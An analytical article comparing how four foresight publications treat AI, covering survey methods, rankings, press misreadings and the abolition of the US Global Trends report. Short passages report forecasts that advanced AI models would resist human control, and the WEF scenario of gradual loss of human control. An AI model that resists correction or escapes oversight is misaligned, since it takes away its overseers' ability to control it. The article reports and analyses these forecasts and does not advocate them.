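# How the Atlantic Council's Global Foresight survey treats AI, compared with the World Economic Forum, Eurasia Group and US intelligence outlooks

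## What is the Global Foresight survey, and what does it say about AI?

Global Foresight is an annual report about the coming decade from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works on US foreign policy and alliances. Since the second edition, it has centred on a survey of strategists about the world ten years ahead. Three other publications cover similar ground. The Global Risks Report, from the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting, ranks a fixed list of global risks by how severe survey respondents judge them. Top Risks, published each January by the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, lists ten political risks for the coming year that the firm's own analysts choose. Global Trends is a public report on the next two decades, published about every four years from 1997 to 2021 by the US National Intelligence Council, the American intelligence agencies'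 centre for long-range analysis.

These publications make different kinds of statements about the future. A forecast usually comes with a probability and a date, and someone can later score it as right or wrong. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30 percent chance, about thirty of them should happen. A severity ranking orders risks by how bad respondents think they would be, without giving probabilities, so a risk can top the list even if every respondent thinks it unlikely. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Perception Survey 2023-2024* (2024), the poll behind one edition of the Global Risks Report, covered 34 risks. Foresight means preparing for several possible futures without claiming to predict which one will happen.

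The Atlantic Council is inconsistent about whether *Global Foresight* offers predictions. In the introduction to *Global Foresight 2036* (February 2026), Peter Engelke, the council's senior fellow for foresight, writes that the future is impossible to predict and that he aims to provoke thought. On its website, the council calls the same edition "the authoritative forecast for the decade ahead". Two years earlier, in *Global Foresight 2024*, staff pointed readers who wanted predictions to the expert survey.

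The survey mostly asks respondents whether they expect something to happen within ten years, and the council publishes the share who do. That share doesn't measure how likely respondents think the event is. If all the respondents thought an event 55 percent likely, they could all answer yes, and the published figure would be 100 percent. If four in ten were certain of it and the rest thought it 45 percent likely, the figure would be 40 percent, although the average probability in the group would be 67 percent.

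### How the council runs the survey

The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, the council's programme on defence and strategy, produces the series. Alongside the survey each recent edition has six "snow leopards", the council's name for developments that few people are watching and that could turn out to matter a great deal. The rest changes from year to year. In 2024 there was a list of risks and opportunities for the next twelve months, each with a probability from low to high, where "medium" meant roughly even odds. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) had three stories set in 2035 instead, and in the one about a hotter planet AI appears as a heavy user of electricity. The 2026 edition added interviews about AI. (Its title, *Global Foresight 2036*, refers to the year respondents were looking towards; earlier titles carried the year of publication.)

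Respondents come from the council's own network. More than 160 people took part at the end of 2022, according to the council's page for *The Global Foresight 2023 survey* (2023), and the number has grown every year since. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reports 288 respondents in November 2023. The same team's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) reports 357, all surveyed shortly after the 2024 US election, and its *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports 447. The latest round ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

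Those 447 people are citizens of 72 countries, the widest spread so far, though 231 are American. The US share has fallen from 60 percent in the 2024 edition to 55 and now 52. More than a fifth of the latest respondents are European, and just under a fifth come from the Global South. After the United States, the largest national groups are from Canada (19), Britain (16) and Colombia (11). Four respondents are from India and one is from China. About three-quarters of the sample are men, and a similar share are over 50. They work in companies, nonprofits, government, universities, consultancies and multilateral bodies.

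The Atlantic Council calls the survey's respondents geostrategists and foresight practitioners. They are experts on world affairs, and some may know a good deal about AI, but the selection doesn't require it. The background questions in the 2024 questionnaire cover citizenship, type of employer, gender and age, but not technical knowledge. The survey's AI results are therefore best read as a record of what well-connected people in foreign policy believe.

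### What respondents expect from AI

AI takes up a small part of a long questionnaire. The table gives the main results, with wording from the survey or its write-up in quotation marks.

| What the council asked | Edition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do respondents expect AI, "on balance, to have a negative or positive impact" on world affairs in the coming decade? | 2024 | 51% positive, 38% negative |
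| The same | 2025 | 58% positive, about 29% negative |
| The same | 2026 | 56% positive, 32% negative |
| "What is the single biggest threat to global prosperity over the next ten years?" | 2025 | 6% chose job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI |
| The same | 2026 | 14% chose it |
| Which field will see "the greatest expansion of global cooperation"? | 2024 | About 14% chose technology governance |
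| Will the world have achieved artificial general intelligence by 2036? | 2026 | 58% said yes |

The last row depends on the survey's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". "Any task" sets a high bar, since a system that beat people at almost everything but failed at one kind of mental work would not qualify. However, a single laboratory system could meet the definition even if nobody used it for anything. The definition also leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist in each field, so two respondents with the same view of where AI is heading could answer differently.

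Fifty-eight percent is still a clear majority, and a striking one for a group chosen for its knowledge of geopolitics. Aylward and colleagues published a dissent alongside the figure. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes and used to work on AI policy at the US National Science Foundation, said it was not certain that current methods lead to AGI. She granted that each generation of models performs better, but doubted that more data and computing power would necessarily produce what she called "true artificial thinking". She also left open whether such thinking is possible at all.

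The question about AI's overall effect is the only one in the table with three years of figures. Optimists outnumbered pessimists each time, by 13 percentage points, then about 29, then 24. Respondents are gloomier about other subjects. In the latest survey, 63 percent expect the world to be worse off in ten years, and more than 40 percent expect another world war, which the council defines as a conflict among great powers on several fronts. Aylward and colleagues note that respondents are more hopeful about AI than the American public.

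Answers to this question provide little evidence of the mounting concern about AI's impact described in the heading over the 2026 results. The negative share rose by three points in a year, but it had fallen by about nine the year before and remains below the 38 percent of the 2024 edition. With samples of this size, a difference of two or three points between two years could easily arise by chance, even if the council had picked its respondents at random. The increase in respondents who name technological job loss as the top threat, from 6 to 14 percent, is too large to dismiss as chance.

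The second question allows each respondent only one choice, so the 14 percent for AI is better read as the share who rank job loss first than as the share who worry about it. Someone who thinks AI will wreck the labour market, but that a war between major powers would be worse for prosperity, is counted only under war. Most of a group could therefore expect machines that equal people at any mental task while only one in seven puts job loss first. War drew 28 percent in the 2025 edition, up from 25 percent in 2024, when climate change led with 37 percent.

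Views of AI differed most by age in 2024. Among respondents over fifty, 56 percent expected AI to do good on balance and 33 percent expected harm. Among those under fifty, 39 percent expected good and 52 percent expected harm. Men leaned positive, by 53 to 36 percent, while women split evenly at 44 percent each. People in the private sector were much more positive than the rest; every other employment group large enough to analyse was either negative or roughly divided. Aylward and colleagues suggested that people who grew up with digital technology might see its dangers more easily, or that younger staff might have more reason to fear automation. They said they could not determine the cause from the data.

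The age gap also affects comparisons over time. About two-thirds of the 2024 respondents were over fifty, compared with roughly three-quarters in 2026. If each age group had kept its 2024 opinions, the older sample would have raised the positive share by one to two points. That would account for part, but not most, of the rise from 51 to 56 percent.

Younger respondents were also more likely to expect international cooperation to grow most in technology governance (24 percent of those under fifty in 2024, compared with 9 percent of older respondents). Climate change was by far the most common answer overall, at 49 percent. Aylward and colleagues took the age gap as a sign that younger people are more concerned. That is plausible, but the question was about where cooperation will grow, not where it is needed. A respondent who was very worried about AI but expected governments to do nothing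 would have picked another field.

The survey also covers leadership in technology generally. In the 2024 edition, 63 percent of respondents expected the United States to be the dominant source of technological innovation in ten years, falling to 58 percent in 2025. In the latest edition, 47 percent named the United States and 44 percent named China. A change in the question may explain some of the last drop, since the earlier version asked in which fields the United States would dominate and the newer one asks respondents to name the leading power.

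### What the survey leaves out

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns outcomes that a question about overall impact cannot measure. These include people being unable to correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes (loss of control), AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend (misalignment), the use of AI to make biological weapons and, at the most extreme, human extinction. No question heading in the Atlantic Council's 2024 questionnaire mentions any of these four outcomes, and the AI findings that Aylward and colleagues wrote up in 2024 and 2026 include no figures on them. In 2025, AI was not among the ten headline findings.

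The 2024 write-up recalls a year of talk about chatbots turning into a superintelligent force beyond human control, then reports that respondents feel "reasonably good" about AI, citing the 51 percent who expect it to have a positive effect. But that figure doesn't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI will probably do more good than harm over ten years, but also sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, would still answer "positive".

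The survey treats nuclear weapons very differently. In the same questionnaire, the council asked which countries would acquire them within ten years and which actors, if any, would use one. Fourteen percent of respondents expected Russia to use one, and 15 percent expected North Korea to. The council is evidently willing to ask about disasters. Its results also suggest that listing a possibility explicitly affects how many people choose it. When the question on nuclear use listed terrorist groups as an explicit option, 20 percent chose them, compared with 3 percent who chose a vaguer option the year before. Nobody knows what share would choose loss of control of AI if it were listed. Others have begun to ask people in similar jobs about it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute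 for Security and Technology, another think tank, that included losing control of advanced AI.

The only AI danger with its own chapter in the 2026 edition is "cultural erasure". In that chapter, one of the edition's "snow leopards", Dominique Ramsawak of the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab argues that models built mostly on English-language material from North America and Western Europe will omit or oversimplify other cultures, such as those of small island states.

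### The 2026 interviews and the chatbot test

The Atlantic Council interviewed five of its own technology specialists on video for "AI and the future", the new part of the 2026 edition, and published edited extracts. It asked them how good AI is at predicting the future, how it will develop over the next year and decade, how revolutionary it is, and whether it will replace people.

They were sceptical about prediction. DeBlanc-Knowles said she would not trust current systems to forecast world affairs reliably, because so much depends on human decisions that follow no stable pattern. She thought AI did well where patterns are stable and the historical record is long, such as in short-range weather, traffic and aircraft maintenance. Using the Super Bowl as an example, she said a model with good data on teams and players might name the likely contenders, but it could not foresee the tackle that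 ends a star's season. Human forecasters can't foresee that either, so the example illustrates the limits of forecasting more than a weakness peculiar to machines.

Trey Herr, who leads the council's work on cybersecurity policy, argued that language models predict the next word, and that a question about the future of the world is too open-ended for that. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a forecast is also a string of words, and the way to judge a model's forecasts is to check many of them against events. Herr saw promise in smaller models built for geopolitics and connected to a relevant database, though he thought they were some way off. Trisha Ray, of the council's GeoTech Center, compared AI to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only through shadows, but she could imagine models and human forecasters doing better together. Graham Brookie, the vice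 president in charge of the technology programmes, said that AI cannot produce new information, only find trends and insights in what people already know.

The council then had its experts give AI chatbots questions from the Global Foresight survey, the same ones the human respondents had answered about 2036. The results are in the videos, but the written report includes none of the chatbots' answers and no score. Their accuracy can't be scored for ten years. Until then, their answers can only be compared with the human panel's, and agreement would prove little because chatbots learn from much the same public commentary that the panel reads. Asking for probabilities on questions that resolve within months would have been a better test of the scepticism in the interviews.

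The five disagreed about the next decade. Emerson Brooking, director of strategy at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, predicted that AI would soon reach "something that feels like a ceiling". He said it has improved exponentially because developers have put exponentially more computing power and energy into it, which cannot continue indefinitely. He gave no date or measure for the ceiling, so his prediction is hard to test. He did suggest watching the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at one time. By his count, it grew from about 4,000 characters when ChatGPT launched to as much as 2 million in popular models, and he thought further exponential growth there might put developers on a path to AGI.

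Other obstacles were economic and political. Herr expected the AI market to be a bubble that bursts, with real losses for ordinary people, and then a new round of innovation using the cheap computing capacity and idle talent left behind. DeBlanc-Knowles cited polling in which 60 percent of American adults did not trust AI to be fair and unbiased, and warned that a run of accidents on top of that distrust could drive away customers and then investors. Brookie was the most bullish and called general AI "highly likely", adding that this need not mean rule by killer robots. That remark is about as close as the printed extracts come to discussing loss of control as safety researchers understand it.

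Ray thought that AI, as people use it now, continued the digital revolution and had not yet changed society as industrialisation did. For 2026 she predicted a rush towards "sovereign AI", in which governments want models that follow national law, serve national security and the domestic economy, and reflect an approved set of values. She added that no country can build every layer of the technology alone.

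Brooking himself worried less about runaway machines than about who could use AI and how much people would rely on it. He thought the most capable systems might become so expensive to run that only a few people could use them. He also imagined that AI might never become very good at predicting the future but would seem good enough that people would hand it the job anyway. Because those systems would be trained only on what people had already thought possible, relying on their advice would keep shrinking the range of futures people could imagine.

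## How do the other three reports treat AI, and why do they differ?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a survey, but its respondents rate dangers instead of saying what they expect to happen. In August and September 2025, 1,302 people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society answered the Global Risks Perception Survey. They all worked from the same list of 33 risks, one of which is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

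### How the Global Risks Report ranks AI

The World Economic Forum's survey ranks risks by likelihood for the current year, and by severity for the next two years and the next ten. For the current-year ranking, respondents pick the one risk they think most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, and the Forum counts the picks. For the other two rankings, they score each risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), and the Forum averages the scores.

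In 2026 AI ranked eighth for the current year, 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Much of this swing comes from how the answers were counted, so the ranks don't show that respondents expect AI to be nearly harmless in 2028 and dangerous again by 2036. For the current year, each respondent picked one risk. Many chose economic conflict between states (18 percent) or armed conflict (14 percent), so AI needed only 4 percent of the picks, or about fifty people, to come eighth. The two-year and ten-year rankings use averages across more than a thousand respondents, which fifty worried people barely change.

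AI's jump from 30th over two years to fifth over ten is more informative, since the same people used the same scale for both. No other risk climbs as far. The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank: respondents may see AI's dangers as distant, or they may count them under other risks. The survey has separate items for misinformation and disinformation (second over two years and fourth over ten), cyber insecurity (sixth over two years) and unemployment (13th and then 14th). Someone who fears faked videos, automated hacking and mass redundancies could score all three highly and see little left for the AI item to cover. But those items are on the ten-year list too, so overlap can't account for the whole jump, and respondents probably do expect AI itself to become more harmful.

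AI's two-year rank has hardly changed in three years. It was 29th in the 2024 edition and 31st in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), which also put misinformation first in both years. On the ten-year list, AI moved from sixth in 2025 to fifth in 2026. Moves of one or two places mean little. If the 33 average scores were spread evenly over two points of the seven-point scale, neighbouring risks would be about 0.06 points apart, and about seventy of the 1,105 people who scored risks could move AI up a place by each raising their AI score by one point. The list of risks also changes between editions. The World Economic Forum added "online harms", a risk closely related to AI, for the 2025 edition.

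Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents are fairly relaxed about technology in the short run. When asked about technological risks, 32 percent expected a calm or stable period over the next two years, and 18 percent expected one over the next ten. Business leaders in some countries are more worried: in the World Economic Forum's separate poll of over 11,000 executives in 116 economies, AI was the top national risk over two years in three countries and among the top five in 20.

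### What "AI at large" argues

The 2026 edition has a chapter on AI's long-term dangers, "AI at large". Its arguments come from the World Economic Forum's own staff and from interviews and workshops with outside experts, not from the survey. They go well beyond what a respondent could express by scoring AI out of seven.

The World Economic Forum cites two estimates for jobs. In one, the world gains 170 million jobs and loses 92 million by 2030. In the other, AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and pushes unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. In the chapter's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together. Owners of capital and highly skilled workers would prosper while much of the middle class lost income. Consumer spending and tax revenue would then fall, leaving governments that already spend heavily on servicing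 their debts with little money to respond. Laid-off professionals, who have more political influence than most displaced workers, could become an angry political force in what the chapter calls a "white-collar rust belt". If AI approached general intelligence, societies might have months rather than years to adapt schools, retraining and social protection.

On society, the chapter argues that people without work might lack purpose even if a government solved the income problem with a universal basic income. It cites evidence linking unemployment to depression and anxiety even in welfare states. It also raises the prospect of "information chaos", in which fakes are so common that a politician can dismiss any real scandal as fake.

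The same part of the chapter calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It describes a gradual process in which AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over one function after another, and human influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks. This could happen without a sudden leap in capability or any system defying an order. The chapter also warns that companies may stop understanding their own systems as developers use AI agents to build better agents. It gives loss of control two short paragraphs, much less space than it gives jobs. Its recommendations deal mainly with retraining, social protection and public education. The one closest to addressing loss of control is a call for countries to agree on minimum standards for safety and transparency.

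The security argument is the most concrete. An automated warning system might mistake a missile test for an attack and set off a rival's automated defences before any leader could step in. Major powers fear falling behind, so they have a reason to deploy quickly and test less. The report also predicts that AI will help small groups design biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

### Eurasia Group's AI entries from 2023 to 2026

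Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) describes the series as a forecast of the political risks most likely to play out during the year. The series involves no poll. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026), the firm's president and chairman, wrote the latest edition, with a short essay on each risk. They also list "red herrings", popular worries that they consider overblown. Because the forecast covers only one year, the list closely follows current events. For example, their draft of 2 January treated an American raid to seize Venezuela's president as one possibility, and the raid took place before the report was published on 5 January.

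AI has appeared in each of the last four editions of Eurasia Group's report, with a different main danger each time. In the 2023 edition, written just after ChatGPT's release, it ranked third. That year's entry, *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (a title ChatGPT supplied), warned that anyone could now produce convincing text, images and video, which would help demagogues win votes and help autocrats spread propaganda abroad and watch their citizens at home. It also warned that companies could face impersonated executives and faked waves of public anger.

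In 2024 the entry moved to fourth place and turned to regulation. Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024) gave four reasons why rules would lag behind the technology. Governments would agree only on weak measures, their attention would drift to wars and the economy, companies and states would abandon voluntary promises once these no longer suited them, and AI would improve faster than anyone could regulate it. For that year, it stressed the dangers of disinformation, with four billion people due to vote, and of powerful models spreading to new countries, companies and rogue actors.

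The next edition, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025), came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It ranked "AI unbound" eighth and predicted that the most advanced models would show increasing signs of resisting human control. It also warned of a growing risk of catastrophic accidents or an uncontrollable "breakout". Meanwhile, safeguards were weakening. Donald Trump had promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI, California's governor had blocked a bill requiring risk assessments for the most expensive models, and distrust between Washington and Beijing made a safety agreement unlikely.

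AI thus fell four places in the year Eurasia Group's description of it became most alarming. A risk's rank depends on the other nine risks on the list, which in 2025 included a breakdown in US-China relations, so AI's overall drop from third to eighth is poor evidence that the firm became less worried about it.

AI stayed eighth in 2026 under the title "AI eats its users", and Bremmer and Kupchan now begin with money. They believe that AI will prove revolutionary, but not soon enough for investors. Models still generate false information and remain unreliable at some tasks, and the Census Bureau found that only about 10 percent of US firms used AI to produce goods or services. Yet Bremmer and Kupchan expect total AI-driven investment to pass $3 trillion by 2030, and they think revenue must grow about tenfold to justify what investors are paying. Developers preparing to sell shares to the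 public are under particular pressure, and cheaper Chinese models limit what they can charge.

Bremmer and Kupchan argue that some companies, facing few rules, will make money in ways that harm their users. They expect advertising inside conversations, the sale of influence based on personal data, erotica, and chatbots designed to keep people talking. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's account of social media, in which platforms attract people with a good free product, lock them in and then make the product worse to extract more money. They argue that a chatbot could do more damage than a social feed because people confide in it and can't tell its advice from a paid recommendation. In a survey they cite, 42 percent of US high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship.

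The last step in the argument is political. People who hand over their thinking and let whoever pays most nudge their opinions make poor citizens of a democracy, and young people who grow up with artificial companions may end up angry and isolated. Bremmer and Kupchan add that this outcome is a choice. They say China restricts consumer chatbots built to maximise engagement, whereas the Trump administration is more likely to rescue the AI industry than to hold it responsible for social harm.

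The financial part of this argument is stronger than the political part. A company that needs revenue and has hundreds of millions of users has a clear reason to sell advertising. It's less clear that those users would find it hard to leave. People stay on social media partly because their friends are there, but a chatbot works just as well if none of your friends use it, and the cheap rivals that put financial pressure on developers also give users alternatives. Lock-in would have to come from emotional attachment or from what the system remembers about its user. Bremmer and Kupchan also point to falling literacy and numeracy scores across the West, but they don't show that AI caused the decline.

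AI's place at eighth understates how much of the 2026 edition concerns it. The second-ranked risk, "Overpowered", is about China's lead in electricity and electrical technology, which AI makes more important. Bremmer and Kupchan write that the United States is betting that whoever builds the best models and reaches AGI first will win, while China is betting on cheap models that it can power and deploy widely. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. In a separate box on a possible collapse of the AI boom, they write that a crash on the scale of 2000 could cut American household wealth by 8 percent and cause a recession, but they don't predict whether or when that will happen.

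### Global Trends 2040

The last Global Trends report came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the series ended in 2025. In it, the National Intelligence Council started with "structural forces" such as technology that shape what governments and societies can do, then sketched scenarios for how the world might respond. This method doesn't produce a ranking. The analysts use words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" for some judgements and leave others open.

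The technology chapter of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Global Trends 2040* treats AI mostly as a useful technology with serious side effects. It predicted that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life, including healthcare, transport and farming. AI would also transform nearly all industries, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others. Authoritarian governments would probably use the growing mass of personal data to monitor and even control their populations. Armies that adopted AI would gain a strong advantage, but the risk of misuse or unintended escalation would also rise.

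The council made few firm claims about AGI. A chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 includes antilock brakes, spam filters and facial recognition, then marks the "emergence and capability" of AGI as unclear. "Runaway AI" appears once, in a list of existential risks with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The analysts called such events improbable and hard to forecast, but thought planning for them could provide some resilience.

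### Why the answers differ

| | Global Foresight 2036 | Global Risks Report 2026 | Top Risks 2026 | Global Trends 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | 447 people from the Atlantic Council's network | 1,302 respondents for the ranks; staff and outside experts for the chapters | Eurasia Group's analysts | US intelligence analysts |
| Time horizon | Ten years | Current year, two years and ten years | One year | About twenty years |
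| Form of the answer | Share of respondents choosing each option | Count of picks for the current year; severity rankings for two and ten years | Ranked list of ten, with essays | Trends and scenarios, unranked |
| Main AI harm named | Job losses and economic disruption | Unemployment, loss of purpose, false information and military escalation | Companies exploiting and manipulating users | Lost jobs, surveillance and riskier warfare |
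| View of AGI | 58% expect it by 2036 | Possible, with no date; would make job disruption faster | A promise that raises investors' hopes and a goal in the US race with China; no date | "Unclear" |
| Does loss of control appear? | No survey question found on it | Yes, as a gradual process, but with no rank of its own | Only indirectly: the near-term threat is "not superhuman machines" | Briefly, as "runaway AI" |

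The time horizon strongly affects how AI ranks. The best evidence is in the Global Risks Report, whose respondents ranked AI 25 places higher over ten years than over two. Comparisons between publishers are harder to interpret because the judges, the lists and the questions all differ. Still, Eurasia Group's one-year limit helps explain why Bremmer and Kupchan call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created" in their introduction but rank AI eighth.

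AI's rank also depends on how each publisher divides up the subject. In 2024 Eurasia Group ranked AI fourth, largely because of disinformation. The Global Risks Report, published the same month, ranked misinformation first on its two-year list and AI 29th. The two publishers shared much of the same fear, but Eurasia Group counted it under AI and the Global Risks Report listed it separately, so comparing only the AI ranks would suggest a sharp disagreement. In 2026 AI came eighth on both one-year lists, but that match is close to a coincidence. The Global Risks Report's ranking reflects about fifty people's picks for AI harm of any kind, while Eurasia Group's reflects two authors' case against a particular business model.

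AI's ranks of eighth out of ten and 30th out of 33 are also not directly comparable. Bremmer and Kupchan rank only the ten risks they select, so eighth place puts AI ahead of every political risk they left out. The World Economic Forum ranks a fixed list of 33 risks, so some must come near the bottom even if respondents consider them all serious.

One person could therefore agree with all of these results. She might expect AGI by 2036, fear severe harm from AI over the decade, think that wars and trade conflicts will do more damage than AI in the next two years, and rank manipulative chatbots eighth among the political risks of 2026. She could be unsure, as the intelligence analysts were in 2021, when AGI would emerge.

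The 2025 editions show a real difference of opinion most clearly. Eurasia Group expected models to resist human control within the year and saw a growing chance of a catastrophic accident, while the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI third from the bottom among risks for the next two years. These views don't strictly contradict each other, since a risk can grow and still be smaller than thirty others. But the World Economic Forum seemed uneasy about this ranking, and warned in the same edition against complacency about AI.

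## Who reads these reports, and how have they been received?

The Atlantic Council calls Global Foresight its "most widely read long-form publication" and takes the series' popularity as a sign that people welcome provocative, forward-looking thinking. But a large readership doesn't show that the survey influences policy. People may read about a coming world war out of curiosity, and governments don't have to act on the findings. Evidence of influence would be a hearing, strategy or planning paper in which officials used a result from the survey.

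### Press coverage in early 2026

The popular-science site IFLScience focused on war in its article about the latest edition of the survey. Felton's *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* begins with the respondents who saw war between major powers as the biggest threat to prosperity, then turns to the 41 percent who expect another world war. Of that group, 43 percent thought the war would start around Taiwan, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. The article then reports that 85 percent of respondents expect more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. AI takes up about three of the thirteen paragraphs, towards the end.

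Those paragraphs include the finding that 73 percent of respondents expect AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human taking part. Felton joked about the contrast with the 56 percent who expect AI's overall impact to be positive. The two answers are compatible, since someone can expect autonomous weapons and still expect larger benefits elsewhere. The weapons question is also about delegation rather than loss of control, because a commander who lets a machine choose targets may still be able to switch it off.

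Felton put "experts" in quotation marks throughout, told readers to take the survey with a generous pinch of salt and recommended Nostradamus to anyone who wanted reassurance. He was less sceptical about the council's remark that expectations of harm from AI are rising, which he repeated without mentioning that the share of respondents expecting harm had fallen by about nine points the year before.

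Politics also led the coverage of Eurasia Group's Top Risks. Axios' *Ian Bremmer*, a short news item, opened with the report's top risk, the "U.S. Political Revolution". It quoted Bremmer and Kupchan's line about AI as humanity's greatest opportunity and danger, then listed the ten risks by title. It explained several titles in brackets, but not "AI eats its users". That entry is mostly about companies exploiting their customers, but a reader could easily have taken the title for a warning about runaway machines.

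Three articles, counting the CNBC story below, are too few to represent the press, but they show how a report's format affects what journalists can take from it. Journalists can quote a percentage from Global Foresight on its own, and Eurasia Group supplies ten catchy titles. The World Economic Forum's ranks are harder to report because each means little without its time horizon.

### How CNBC misread AI's rank

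Brewer and Handley's CNBC story on the Global Risks Report, *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business*, got this wrong. They wrote that AI had "soared higher and faster than any other" issue in the survey, and that it had ranked 30th in the short term "as of last year" and now stood fifth in the long term.

Both ranks come from the 2026 edition, in which the same respondents scored AI over two time horizons. To see whether concern grew over the year, a reader has to compare the same time horizon in two editions:

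| AI's severity rank | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Over two years | 31st | 30th |
| Over ten years | 6th | 5th |

Each row of the table shows the change from one year to the next, and AI rose one place in each. Brewer and Handley instead compared the two figures in the right-hand column, which differ only in how far ahead respondents were looking, and presented the difference as a change over time.

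Respondents ranked AI 30th on one list and fifth on the other during the same weeks of 2025. It is easy to mistake this for a rise over time, because AI "climbs" further than any other risk between the two lists and the 30th-place ranking does date from "last year".

The actual results suggest that business and political leaders hold a fairly stable belief that most of the harm from AI lies further off. The misreading, a jump of 25 places in a year, would suggest that something had suddenly frightened them. The headline also mixes time frames by pairing tariffs with AI as top risks. Economic confrontation between states leads the two-year list, while AI's high rank is on the ten-year list.

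Brewer and Handley reported the Forum's warning about loss of control, which neither of the other two articles mentioned. They connected it to the convergence of machine learning and quantum computing, but didn't mention that the Forum's chapter on AI also describes people gradually handing over decisions to machines, which wouldn't require a quantum computer.

### How Global Trends ended

The National Intelligence Council wrote Global Trends for readers in government. It usually published the report in the first months of a new administration, after analysts had spent months preparing it under the previous one, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The timing was useful to newly appointed officials, who had not yet settled their plans, but a new president might distrust an outlook prepared under his predecessor.

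In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the council that produced Global Trends. She also dropped the 2025 edition, which the team had already drafted. Both decisions were part of a much larger reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the council. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported that the office would shrink from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300.

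In its *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's office (ODNI) accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. According to the fact sheet, her team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President’s national security priorities".

ODNI didn't quote the draft or name the standards it said the draft had broken. It also made no specific argument about cost. The fact sheet lists annual savings of $7 million to $40 million from each of four other units, but none from the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's case therefore depends on the charge of bias. Conflict with the president's priorities is weak evidence of bias, because an honest twenty-year outlook could easily conflict with a president's four-year programme.

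According to Straight Arrow News, former officials told the *New York Times* that the real problem was the report's treatment of climate change, which had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "offensive and wrong". He warned that the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without Global Trends. Sullivan is not neutral, since he served in the administration under which analysts prepared the draft.

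Paul Pillar, a former senior analyst on the council, gave a more detailed reply in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that hardly any intelligence product is further removed from current policy disputes, except answers to narrow technical questions such as the range of a foreign gun. The reports are removed from those disputes mostly because they look fifteen to twenty years ahead, but also because the analysts describe problems that governments might face and leave the solutions to others. Pillar credited earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

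His argument makes Gabbard's charge less plausible, but it is based on earlier editions and can't show what was in the 2025 draft. He also doesn't address how a report without recommendations can be political through the problems its analysts choose to cover. An administration that considers climate policy a mistake may see a long discussion of climate change as advocacy. Publishing the draft would have let outsiders judge whether it was political.

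Gabbard's earlier treatment of the council gives her critics some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that she dismissed its chair and vice chair in 2025 after it concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That finding contradicted Donald Trump's legal rationale for deporting alleged gang members without due process. According to ODNI's fact sheet, however, she removed the council's former leadership for leaking classified information.

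Suspicion between policymakers and analysts is much older than this dispute. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* quotes a 1995 complaint by Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, that analysts sometimes used their claim to independence to hide ignorance or policy bias. Griffin accepts that the tension is real but points out that policy overrode independent analysis before the Iraq War, with bad results.

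By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Global Trends would return, and the National Intelligence Council had lost many of the people who might have written it. About 20 of its staff left or lost their posts around the time of Gabbard's departure in June, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) described a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the council.

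Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, mentions new limits on executive travel and the end of plans for a firing range and a private dining room, but does not mention a return to long-range forecasting. Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, writes that Clayton has also asked some former staff to come back, and cites an NBC News report that the office has fewer than 1,000 employees.

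Rebuilding the team would be slow. The council borrows most of its analysts from other agencies, and in November the CIA was reluctant to lend them, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026). An edition timed for the next presidential term, which begins in January 2029, would need a team in place well before then.

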